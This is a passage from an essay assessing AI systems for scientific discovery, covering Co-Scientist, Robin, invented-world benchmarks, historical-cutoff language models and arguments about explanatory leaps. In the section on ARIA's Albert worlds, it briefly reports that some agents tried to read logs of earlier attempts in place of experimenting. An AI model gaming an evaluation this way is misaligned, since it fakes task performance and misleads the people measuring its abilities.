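Even a thorough search can only establish that nobody has published an idea. To find out whether it is true, someone has to test it. Google's Co-Scientist is a system for proposing hypotheses that laboratories can test, built from several copies of the company's Gemini 2.0 model with different instructions. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, published in Nature, describe how it works:

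1. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and the system turns it into criteria for a good hypothesis.
2. A generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate among experts.
3. A reflection agent reviews the drafts. It quickly discards weak ones, searches for earlier work on the rest, and can break a hypothesis into assumptions to check separately.
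4. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs. For the leading ones, it simulates a debate before picking a winner.
5. An evolution agent improves, combines or simplifies the winners, and the new versions enter the tournament. Another agent collects recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions.
6. Scientists choose which of the top-ranked hypotheses to test in a laboratory.

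In most of this process, Gemini evaluates its own output. The tournament uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player gains points for winning, and more for beating a stronger opponent. Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose as the system ran for longer, so later hypotheses tended to beat earlier ones. But the ratings reflect only Gemini's judgments, which could be wrong.

Biomedical experts also ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ranking would give each an average of 2.5, so the lead is slight, and the sample is small.

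### Thirty drug candidates for leukaemia

The laboratory results are more informative. Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The system searched 2,300 approved drugs and ranked the candidates. The researchers gave the top 30 to cancer specialists, who chose five to test on cells in dishes. Three slowed the cells' growth or killed them.

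People had chosen the disease, the list of drugs and the five finalists. The three successful drugs were not new ideas for leukaemia, as all had some earlier evidence in their favour. One of them, the melanoma drug binimetinib, had already shown limited success in a clinical trial in leukaemia patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead.

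Three out of five also means little without a comparison. Long before language models, researchers looked for new uses of old drugs by searching databases of genes and drug effects or by testing whole collections of drugs on cells. Gottweis and colleagues do not report how many candidates from such methods would have passed the same test, or how many would have passed if the specialists had chosen from the full list themselves. If specialists could also get three out of five without Co-Scientist, the system might save them time, but it would not have found better candidates.

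In another round, the researchers asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. The specialists chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The researchers measured the concentration needed to halve the cells' growth, in nanomoles per litre, so a lower number means a stronger effect:

| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
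| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the comparison cells. But two of the four types of leukaemia cell needed at least four times as much KIRA6 as the comparison cells, so the drug would harm other cells before it harmed those two types. The researchers suggest that KIRA6 may work best against leukaemias whose cells resemble stem cells, which is a testable conjecture.

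The proposal to use KIRA6 meets a modest version of the standard for epistemically constructive novelty, because nobody had reported trying the compound against this disease and it passed a first test. Many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish still fail in patients. Like Swanson's proposal of fish oil, the idea combined known facts into a new conjecture. Scientists had already considered blocking the same protein in leukaemia with other substances, and Co-Scientist itself rated the idea as only moderately novel.

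Microbiologists also asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA, some of which carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread between different species of bacteria. They had already worked out the answer but had not yet published it. The DNA travels inside shells like those of viruses, and the shells can attach to tails from different viruses, which let them enter different bacteria. Within two days, Co-Scientist had ranked this explanation first. It could not have looked up the finished result, although earlier papers may have implied much of it. The microbiologists had also given it a question that they knew was worth asking and could be answered.

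### Robin

The same week, Nature published a paper on Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse. Robin also interprets experimental results and uses them to form its next hypotheses. According to *Robin* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, a user supplies only the name of a disease. Agents then search the literature and suggest treatments and ways to test them, and a model ranks the suggestions by comparing them in pairs. After people do the laboratory work, an agent called Finch analyses the raw data, and Robin proposes new hypotheses.

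Robin's best-known result concerns dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Cells at the back of the eye normally clear away debris from the cells that detect light. Robin proposed that ripasudil, an eye drug used for glaucoma, would increase this clearing, and an experiment confirmed that it did. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a follow-up experiment that measured gene activity suggested that ABCA1, a gene that helps cells get rid of fats, was part of the explanation.

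This is closer to Peirce's account of science than a list of drug candidates is. A hypothesis led to an experiment, and the data from a later experiment suggested another hypothesis, which nobody had supplied at the start. But the ABCA1 explanation still needs its own test, and increased clearing by cells in a laboratory does not establish that ripasudil protects anyone's sight. *FlowSearch* (2025) reports that Robin worked on ten diseases in about ten weeks, so the macular degeneration result is the most successful of several attempts.

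In a piece published alongside the two papers in Nature, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine described a discovery cycle with AI involved in every step, as Clinical Laboratory International reports. People were also involved in every cycle, choosing the diseases and carrying out the experiments.

### A CRISPR-like system and a dispute over guidance

Anthropic announced a biological finding in September 2026 that seemed to involve less human direction. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling the bacterial immune system CRISPR. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

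The finding could be an example of a model revealing a gap in a field's knowledge, because it points to something unexplained, as the 1987 report on CRISPR itself did. How much credit the agents deserve depends on whether they noticed something odd themselves or were told what to look for.

That is now in dispute. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as saying the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that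 Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that the company's biology team cannot read them.

Both accounts could be true, since two groups searching the same databases may find the same thing. A full record of people's instructions to the agents, like the one Schmitt published with his proof, would help show who directed the search. Until one is available, the case is weak evidence that models can find gaps by themselves.

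### Many proposals, few different ideas

A model can produce thousands of hypotheses in a day, but many may repeat the same idea. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas for each topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct. New ideas became rarer as the list grew, even though the program had shown the model the titles of its earlier ideas and instructed it to avoid repetition. Gupta and Pruthi found that the titles of proposals from the same program were less varied than the titles of human papers on the same topics.

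Using several models adds less variety than one might expect. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group compared time to a weaver.

Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, studied inventions as well as phrases. The October 2026 version of their benchmark, Kombine, gives models two unrelated things and asks them to find a connection, which is a test of what Boden calls combinational creativity. It has three tasks:

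- **Association** requires a chain of true facts. For example, one model got from radio to the Milky Way through a hit song about Vincent van Gogh and his painting *The Starry Night*.
- **Analogy** requires matching relationships. Dust mites live on a mattress much as barnacles live on a blue whale, so a model turned the vacuum cleaner into a drone that grooms whales.
- **Blending** requires a description that fits both things and a new concept that draws on both. From Adam Smith and bacteria, a model invented a "market colony", whose members create order through local signals.

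The researchers compared 35 models with 75 adults recruited online:

| Share of answers that were valid | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 59% | 22% |
| Analogy | 53% | 33% |
| Blending | 43% | 13% |

People scored below nearly every model on each task. But the participants were not selected for scientific or artistic ability, any question they skipped counted as a failure, and language models judged the answers. The result shows that current models are better at this exercise than a typical adult, but scientists working in their own field may do much better.

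When blending two things, the models mainly struggled to find a description that fitted both. For photosynthesis and bread, for example, one leading model's description included a starchy material full of air pockets made by living things, which fits bread but not photosynthesis. When the description did fit both, the concept the models built on it was coherent 97% of the time.

The models also tended to invent similar things. About one in five of their 2,070 inventions shared at least two features with another model's invention for the same pair. Given opera and documentary film, one model invented a "testimony opera" and another a "docu-opera". Both set recorded testimony to music and used archive footage. Models from the same company were 2.3 times as likely to overlap as models from different companies.

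Some overlap is hard to avoid, because almost any blend of opera and documentary film will include music and footage. This may be why 37% of the blends overlapped but fewer than 3% of the analogies did. Schapiro and colleagues report these rates only for models, so it is unclear whether people's responses would have overlapped less. They did find that models more often named famous people and places, while people more often used everyday objects and feelings.

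Conversation between models doesn't necessarily add variety to their ideas. The blog AI Central describes a 2026 experiment in which three AI agents talked for up to 1,000 rounds without a topic or new information. The range of their ideas narrowed until they were rewording the same idea, which the researchers called "semantic collapse". Thirteen attempts to prevent it failed, including one that gave the agents the personas of well-known thinkers.

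The experiment suggests that agents need something outside their conversation to keep it from going in circles, and people shut in a room with no topic might need the same. The blog, which promotes its own AI writing product, goes too far in concluding that AI can't do anything new by itself. The agents in the experiment had nothing to read, measure or test, unlike those that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem.

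### Why variety matters for conjecture

If every model gives the same answer, that does not matter to a user who wants one good answer, but it does matter in a search for new knowledge, because most conjectures fail and one success can make up for many failures.

Suppose a laboratory can test 20 proposals. One model's proposals each have a 30% chance of being right, but they amount to only five different ideas. Another model's proposals each have only a 10% chance, but all 20 are different. If the ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one is right is

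1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83% for the first model, and 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% for the second.

The second model is the better choice here, even though its average proposal is much worse. Experts who scored the proposals one at a time would prefer the first model.

Sameness across models does similar harm to a whole field. If ten laboratories consult ten models and get the same suggestion, they may all run the same experiment and leave other possibilities untested. Agreement between the models could also look like independent support, although it may come from similar training data. Asking more astronomers about Mercury's orbit in 1859 would not have helped if they all took Newton's theory for granted.

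Ghafouri (2025) argues in *The Variance Paradox* that sameness may eventually help. If models describe every field in similar terms, researchers may more easily notice that a method from one field would solve a problem in another. This is plausible for combinations like Swanson's. But Ghafouri expects the benefit only if people actively select and recombine what the models produce, and presents the argument as a framework for future tests rather than a measured effect.

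In the meantime, laboratories can take steps to get more varied hypotheses. Co-Scientist has an agent that groups similar hypotheses so that scientists see a range of ideas rather than many versions of one. Combining suggestions from people and models may add more variety than consulting another model, because the two groups answered so differently in Kombine. Neither method ensures that the right explanation is among the candidates.

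## Tests in invented worlds and with historical training data

A current model can explain why moving clocks run slow because it has read many accounts of Einstein's theory of relativity, so its answer does not show whether it could have found the theory on its own. Telling the model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't solve this problem, because the instruction does not reliably remove what it learned about later events (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026, *Time Machine Experiments*).

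Some researchers have tried to get around the problem by inventing a world whose laws appear in no text, and others by training a model only on text older than the discovery.

### A taught theory that fails

*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a text-based world of five derelict spaceships. It contains 36 objects (including feeders, printers and signal beacons) and 11 instruments that record what the objects do. Time runs in cycles of 24 ticks, and after each cycle everything resets except the model's notes.

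Before its first move, the model learns the theory that the ships' crews worked by, which treats every object as a separate individual with its own rate of work. In a demonstration, five predictions from this theory are all exactly right. The model then has 200 actions to move around, read instruments, wait or carry out maintenance. It has to explain why work nearly stops across all the ships at the end of each cycle, and predict three instrument readings that will follow an intervention it has never seen.

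As the model explores, it finds events that the theory doesn't predict, but each is easy to explain on its own. Two printers on different ships never work during the same tick, which could mean they share a power supply. One beacon goes silent exactly when another answers, which could mean they use the same channel. A model can keep the old theory by adding a new cause for each anomaly, as Le Verrier kept Newton's theory by proposing the planet Vulcan.

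The real explanation, which accounts for all the anomalies, is that every object has a hidden label and objects with the same label are one individual. An individual can act only once per tick, so its objects take turns. Some kinds of maintenance change an object's label, which moves it to a different individual. Late in each cycle, scheduled maintenance groups the 36 objects into nine individuals, so at most nine objects can act in any tick. The theory worked in the demonstration only because the objects used there shared their labels with no other objects.

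To reach this explanation, a model has to make a representation change, because no instrument shows the labels or the individuals behind the objects. It also has to connect evidence from different ships. Li and colleagues varied these two difficulties separately:

- **Representation.** In the *open* versions, the model has to work out the hidden law. In the *disclosed* versions, a document states the law in general terms but leaves out which objects share a label, which actions change it and when the stall begins.
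- **Evidence.** In the *scattered* versions, the model has to collect related readings one at a time. In the *aligned* versions, transcripts put some of them side by side.

The researchers listed 18 findings that lead towards the hidden law. A finding counted only if the model had obtained the evidence for it and written the conclusion in its notes. Another language model judged the notes, and on a sample its judgments agreed well with those of three human experts.

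### One attempt at the hidden law

In its most active attempt, in an open and scattered version, GPT-5.6 Sol investigated sensibly but still failed. At action 47, it fed one of the animals that graze on the ships. A counter of distinct individuals then rose from 16 to 17, and the model attributed the increase to the feeding. It soon found that the counter rose at the same point in a cycle even when nobody fed anything, and it withdrew the claim in its notes.

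In its next, better-controlled experiments, the model removed entries from the ships' registry and compared the count with that of an undisturbed cycle. Removing one entry raised the count by one until tick 20, when it fell to nine as it always did. The model wrote that this confirmed "a component split".

That was close to the truth, because the action had changed the entry's hidden label and separated it from the individual it belonged to. But the model also described the registry entries as bridges between objects, which its experiments did not establish. It predicted readings of 0, 8 and 16, but the correct readings were 35, 3 and 18.

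Gemini 3.6 Flash ran no experiments in the same version of the world. It attributed the stall to capacity falling below a critical threshold, stopped with 131 actions left, and also predicted all three readings wrongly.

### Rejecting a theory and replacing it

Eleven models played 12 variations of the world in each of the four conditions, through a simple program that showed them their notes and past observations. In the open versions, they rejected the taught claim that every object is a separate individual in 46.1% of episodes on average, ranging from 0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 100% for Claude Opus 5. No model proposed the hidden label or restated the laws using new variables, such as turns and places in a queue.

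The table gives the average number of findings, out of 18. The last two systems ran in their makers' own software and played only four variations.

| System | Open, scattered | Open, aligned | Disclosed, scattered | Disclosed, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eleven models | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.5 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
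| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 7.2 | 8.5 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

Disclosing the law added only about one finding on average, and aligning the evidence added about half of one. With scattered evidence, disclosure also made the models experiment more, raising their requests for maintenance from 5 to nearly 15 per episode. Disclosure helped Gemini 3.1 Pro greatly but did not help Claude Opus 5. Models that received the concept still did not work out how it applied, so a missing concept can't be the only obstacle.

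The models failed to propose the hidden label, but in the open versions only five of 251 episodes contained all the planned evidence for either a new entity or new variables. The model did not propose what the evidence pointed to in any of those five. This is discouraging, but the sample is small. The other 246 episodes are better evidence of how models explore than of what they can infer. Li and colleagues have not tested people in this world, so nobody knows how many would find the label within 200 actions.

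A scripted program gathered the readings needed for the prediction in 39 actions, but its designers already knew the law. In a separate check, a model given those readings in a single prompt still did not predict the outcome correctly.

### Stronger systems and more time

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra ran in Claude Code and Codex, which let them plan, keep files and run programs. They averaged 7.6 and 7.1 findings, against 3.5 for the eleven models on the same variations. Both the models and the software differed, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. But the software may not be the main reason for the higher averages. When five of the eleven models received extra procedures for criticising their own accounts, testing rival explanations or evolving a set of candidates, each procedure added less than half a finding.

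Claude Fable 5.1 also restated the laws in terms of new variables in five of its eight open episodes. It made this representation change without the document that described the law. However, it had all the planned evidence for its new variables in only one of those five episodes, and neither system proposed the hidden label in an open episode.

In that episode Fable took 89 readings, made 38 interventions and repeated a puzzling experiment in a later cycle to confirm the result. It predicted 16, 1 and 21, and the true values were 16, 1 and 20. It had listed 20 in its notes as the most likely alternative for the last reading.

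No system predicted all three readings correctly within 200 actions. Li and colleagues then replayed one variation with larger budgets. With 600 actions and both kinds of help, Fable predicted all three correctly and derived them from the hidden law in its notes. No system did so in an open version. GPT-5.6 Sol had 2,000 actions but spent 92% of them waiting, so more actions help only if a model can identify what to investigate next.

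### Albert's five worlds

Models have done better in another set of invented worlds. ARIA, a British agency that funds research, built a system called Albert to test whether models can discover rules they could not have read about. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each has about five rules, which produce behaviour unlike anything on Earth.

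Albert divides the work among several copies of a model. One copy explores the world with three to six instruments. Then one proposes hypotheses and experiments, another chooses which to pursue, and a third carries out the experiment. They repeat this cycle until the copy in charge decides the theory is complete or 24 hours have passed.

GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics, and each of those three worlds had rules that no model found. If every world had five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of 25 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 16. Earlier models, going back to Gemini 2.5 Pro, generally scored lower, and according to ARIA, performance improved significantly over the six months before June 2026.

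These scores are generous in two ways. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only its best run. If a model were equally likely to find one, two or three rules in a run, it would average two rules per run, but its best of three runs would average about 2.7. ARIA also didn't penalize incorrect rules, so a theory with three correct rules and ten false ones scored the same as one with just the three correct rules.

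Gemini and GPT models did the scoring, but they agreed with each other and people checked many of the results. The scoring was the same for every model, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores. The ranking still favours models whose results vary a lot or that list many rules.

In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, so ARIA isolated the runs. It also keeps the rules secret to keep them out of future training data, but this prevents outsiders from judging how alien the rules are. ARIA calls the worlds completely observable, which suggests that they contain no hidden entity like UltraDiscovery's individuals and may require less conceptual change.

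### Rules that people wrote

People write the rules of an invented world, so a model may find them by drawing on ideas it has already read about. UltraDiscovery's law does not appear in physics textbooks, but a programmer would recognise parts of it, because on a computer several names can refer to the same process, and requests can queue while the process handles one at a time. A model that proposed the hidden label might therefore be applying a familiar idea to a strange setting, though that would still be an impressive discovery within the world.

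UltraDiscovery tests part of the ability to find gaps, because nothing marks a reading as unexpected. The model has to notice that two printers never work together and decide that this matters. But the model is told in its instructions that the stall needs an explanation, and ARIA's agents are likewise told that there are hidden rules to discover.

ARIA raises the related concern that tests may accidentally favour models if models help to build the invented worlds. Tests based on historical discoveries avoid this problem because they use the real laws of physics instead of rules designed for a test.

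### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, asked whether a model trained only on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, turned a similar idea into a proposed test of superintelligence. A later version drops that label and asks whether an AI can produce transformative science. It works as follows:

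1. Developers submit a system and describe how they train it.
2. Experts choose a historical breakthrough and assemble the knowledge available before it. The system learns only from this collection.
3. The testers explain the problems that scientists faced at the time, without hinting at the solution.
4. The system can request experiments. The testers supply results that scientists of the period had or could have obtained. If an experiment was beyond the period's techniques, the system can devise its own approach.
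5. The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one or goes beyond it.

A solution can pass this test even if it looks different from the original, and the system can gather evidence. But the third step is hard to get right. For special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, the proposal is to ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had measured time dilation by then. It was a consequence of the theory, so asking about it would reveal much of the answer.

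It is also hard to judge whether a system's theory is equivalent to the historical discovery. By 1904 the physicist Hendrik Lorentz had published the equations that relate measurements made by moving observers, but he still assumed that light travels through a medium called the ether. A system that reproduced Lorentz's theory would have most of the mathematics of special relativity without Einstein's understanding of space and time. The testers would have to decide whether that is a pass, and the equations would already be in the training data.

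Thomas Wolf proposes testing models on a very recent discovery, which would avoid the need to train a model only on old text. However, Wolf acknowledges that most models have been trained on nearly all available human knowledge, so testers would need a discovery that had not yet reached the training data.

### A model that stops at 1900

In one of the first direct attempts at such a rediscovery, Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on text from before 1900 and gave it observations from experiments that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. In response, the model stated that light consists of definite quantities of energy and suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla interpreted these answers as glimpses of intuition from a model too small to reason properly.

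That caution is justified. The prompts brought together the relevant observations, whereas physicists had to pick them out from everything else that was puzzling at the time. Some of the ideas were also older than 1900. Isaac Newton had thought that light consists of particles, so a model trained on old books could describe light as coming in separate portions without inferring anything from the experiments. Planck and Einstein made the idea testable by relating the energy of each portion to the light's frequency.

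Modern ideas may also have reached GPT-1900 through its training as a chatbot. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) notes that this training used replies written freely by modern language models. Such replies can carry modern assumptions even if they never mention a modern discovery.

### Talkie and TypewriterLM

Two larger projects have focused on building better historical models. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions and ideas, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They do not report that Talkie has rediscovered any of them.

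One test was whether historical models could learn Python, a programming language that did not exist in 1930. After seeing a few example programs, the models solved a small number of new problems. In one case, Talkie saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the function that decodes it. It only had to change a plus sign to a minus sign, but that suggests some grasp of how to reverse an operation. All the correct programs were either single lines or small changes to the examples.

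Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, a language model with 7.2 billion parameters and a training-data cutoff of 1913, two years before general relativity. They trained it for about two and a half passes over 54 billion tokens of English text, mostly from books in Harvard's library. They mention the Einstein test as a use for historical models but did not run it.

English text is a poor basis for that test because Einstein, Max Planck and many of the other physicists involved published in German. The English collection includes accounts of some of their work but lacks much of what Einstein could read. Levine and colleagues plan to add other languages to Talkie's training data.

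### How later knowledge gets in

Text written after a historical model's cutoff date can end up in its training data by accident, because some old books have modern introductions or footnotes and some modern documents carry the wrong date. An early, smaller version of Talkie could identify Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

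TypewriterLM gave correct answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to journals and other serials, which a library may list under the year of the first issue, so later volumes got past the date filter. This error is particularly serious for a test on relativity, because physicists published their work in long-running journals.

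To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked historical models about events before and after their cutoffs. One version of TypewriterLM gave the correct year and further correct details for 0.1% of later events and only 6.2% of earlier ones, though its training text must have covered many of the earlier events. If the model recalls only about one in sixteen events in its training text, each later event it recalls could mean that about sixteen leaked. This estimate is rough, but it shows that testing a model with poor recall can understate the leakage in its training data, and a single leaked page could be enough to invalidate a rediscovery test.

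Turning a historical model into a chatbot can also introduce modern influences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Talkie's replies during training, and Claude Opus 4.6 took part in practice conversations. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this shaped Talkie's behaviour, and that the smaller version wrote in listicles after this training. A modern judge might also give higher scores to answers that agree with modern physics, even without instructions to do so.

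Luo and colleagues took more care to keep modern knowledge out of TypewriterLM's practice answers, which could contain only words from a historical source passage, apart from a short list of common function words and minor corrections. Claude Opus still wrote the first set of questions, which people then checked for modern knowledge. Yakura and colleagues argue that researchers must check the finished chatbot for knowledge from after the cutoff, because it may have some even if the collection of training text contains none.

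### Too little old text

The historical models are also much weaker than current ones. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on difficult multiple-choice questions from school science, on which guessing would score about 25%. The table also shows the share of earlier events for which each chatbot version correctly gave the year and further details.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | School science | Earlier events recalled |
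|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% | not tested |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the science questions, so its failure to discover relativity would be almost no evidence about whether language models could do so in principle. The questions are modern, which puts historical models at some disadvantage, but that can't explain the whole gap between them and modern models. When Levine and colleagues compared Talkie with a model of the same design trained on web text, removing questions that made no sense in 1930 only halved the gap.

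Poor transcription makes the shortage worse. Conventional scanning software garbles much of the old text that exists on paper. For the same amount of computing, a model trained on such transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which would undermine a test that relies on the model not having seen them.

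Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be much better than Talkie but still far weaker than the models that failed to find UltraDiscovery's hidden label. Unless researchers learn to train much better models on the same amount of text, the systems most likely to pass the Einstein test will be ones whose training data already contains the answer.

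## The argument that language models cannot make explanatory leaps

The claim that a language model could not have discovered general relativity rests on argument, because nobody has yet trained a historical model capable enough to make the Einstein test informative. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues for this claim in detail. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, worked on the theorem-proving system AlphaProof and has a high opinion of what machines can prove.

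He starts with a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. A line jumps from sense experience to axioms, which are a theory's unproven starting assumptions. Deduction then leads from the axioms to consequences that people can check against experience. Zahavy thinks models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but can't make the jump. His argument has five premises:

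1. Inventing a theory like general relativity requires new axioms.
2. Deduction cannot supply them, because it has to start from axioms.
3. Induction cannot supply them when the old theory makes almost no errors, because the data then give no reason to replace it.
4. The axioms therefore come from abduction, which in physics depends on simulating physical experience.
5. Language models have no physical experience to draw on.

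He concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of inventing such a theory. The first premise is easy to accept for general relativity, but it limits the conclusion to science that needs new axioms. Swanson's fish-oil proposal and Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune did not need any.

### Einstein's route to general relativity

Einstein's special theory of relativity compared only observers moving at constant velocity. In 1907, while writing a review of it, he realized that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity, which he later called the happiest thought of his life. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates steadily through empty space. If she lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor reaches both at the same moment, so they seem to her to fall together, as they would on Earth without air.

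In Newton's theory, this happens on Earth because two quantities have the same value. Inertial mass, mᵢ, measures how strongly a body resists acceleration, and gravitational mass, m_g, measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. A falling body's acceleration a satisfies

mᵢ × a = m_g × g,

where g is the strength of gravity, so all bodies fall alike only if the two masses are equal. Loránd Eötvös had confirmed this to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory gave no reason for it. Einstein proposed that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, which is called the *equivalence principle*. The two masses then have to be equal.

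By 1912 Einstein had concluded that gravity bends light and slows clocks. He also saw that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, so he turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann for help. Zahavy lists seven requirements that the two wanted the theory to meet. For example, it had to cover accelerated observers and reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak and unchanging.

In 1913 Grossmann found an expression for curvature that was very close to the right one. He and Einstein rejected it because they thought it failed to reproduce Newton's law. The geometry was sound, but they had made a false assumption about unchanging gravitational fields. They instead published ten complicated equations with no clear geometric meaning.

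Those equations gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and could not account for rotation. In November 1915 Einstein returned to his earlier idea that the theory should work in every coordinate system, and submitted four papers in four weeks. The last contained the finished equations:

R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κT_ik.

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy that produce it. A week earlier, Einstein had announced that the nearly finished theory explained Mercury's orbit.

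### What deduction can supply

Zahavy concedes that a language model could have done much of the deduction behind relativity. He thinks a model searching the literature for inconsistencies could have noticed that James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, with its constant speed of light, conflicts with Newton's absolute time. Given Einstein's assumptions of 1915, it could plausibly have derived the final equations and Mercury's orbit. It might even have corrected Einstein's 1913 mistake by systematically dropping assumptions to see which one caused it.

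Searching all 128 subsets of the seven requirements, which a computer could do quickly, would not have corrected that mistake, because the false assumption about unchanging fields was not one of the requirements. Einstein and Grossmann made it implicitly when they checked one of them, so a model would first have had to notice the assumption. Writing the derivation in Lean would have revealed it.

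Zahavy also counts proposing a field theory of gravity modeled on Maxwell's equations as deduction. But Maxwell's equations don't imply that gravity obeys similar ones, so the proposal is a conjecture by analogy. If models can make this conjecture, as Zahavy seems to allow, they can already do some of what he assigns to abduction.

The second premise is true within a single theory, since nobody deduces a theory's axioms from inside it, but an axiom of one theory can be a consequence of another. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes a reply to Zahavy by Yong Zheng-Xin, who points to Richard Feynman's later route to general relativity. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, assumed that a massless particle carries gravity, and reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction.

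Feynman's derivation shows that imagining a fall is not the only way to arrive at general relativity. It doesn't show that anyone could have deduced the theory in 1915, because quantum field theory did not exist then and Feynman knew which equations he was trying to reach.

### When the old theory has almost no errors

Zahavy argues that a system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have found almost no errors to reduce in the physics of 1907. Newton's laws were extremely accurate, and astronomers attributed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, to a hypothetical planet called Vulcan. Arthur Eddington measured the bending of starlight near the Sun only after Einstein had finished general relativity.

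Zahavy is arguing against the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who regards discovery as a kind of data compression. One version of this idea, *minimum description length*, prefers the theory with the smallest total of

length of the theory + length of the data when described with the theory's help.

Errors make the second part longer, because it must record each departure from the theory's predictions. Newton's theory makes few errors, so its second part is short. But the length of the first part also counts, and a theory that needs a separate assumption that the two kinds of mass are equal is longer, other things being equal, than one in which their equality follows from something else. Compression can therefore favour a unified theory even when there are no anomalies to explain.

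Zahavy anticipates this objection and replies that a theory's simplicity often becomes visible only at the end, and that Einstein went through abandoned mathematics and wrong equations to reach his. A system seeking compression might have kept Newton's theory and posited an extra planet rather than adopt curved geometry, which makes things more complicated before it makes them simpler.

This is a good reason to expect the search to be difficult, but not to think that compression favours the wrong theory. A program that kept only its best theory so far would have discarded the equations of 1913, but one that kept many unfinished candidates might have progressed beyond them.

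Zahavy's reply is stronger when we consider how to measure a theory's length. General relativity takes one line in the notation of curved geometry, but explaining that notation to someone who knows only Newton's mathematics takes many pages. We can use compression to favor a new way of representing the problem once somebody has tried it, but not to work out which one to try.

### Does the leap need a body?

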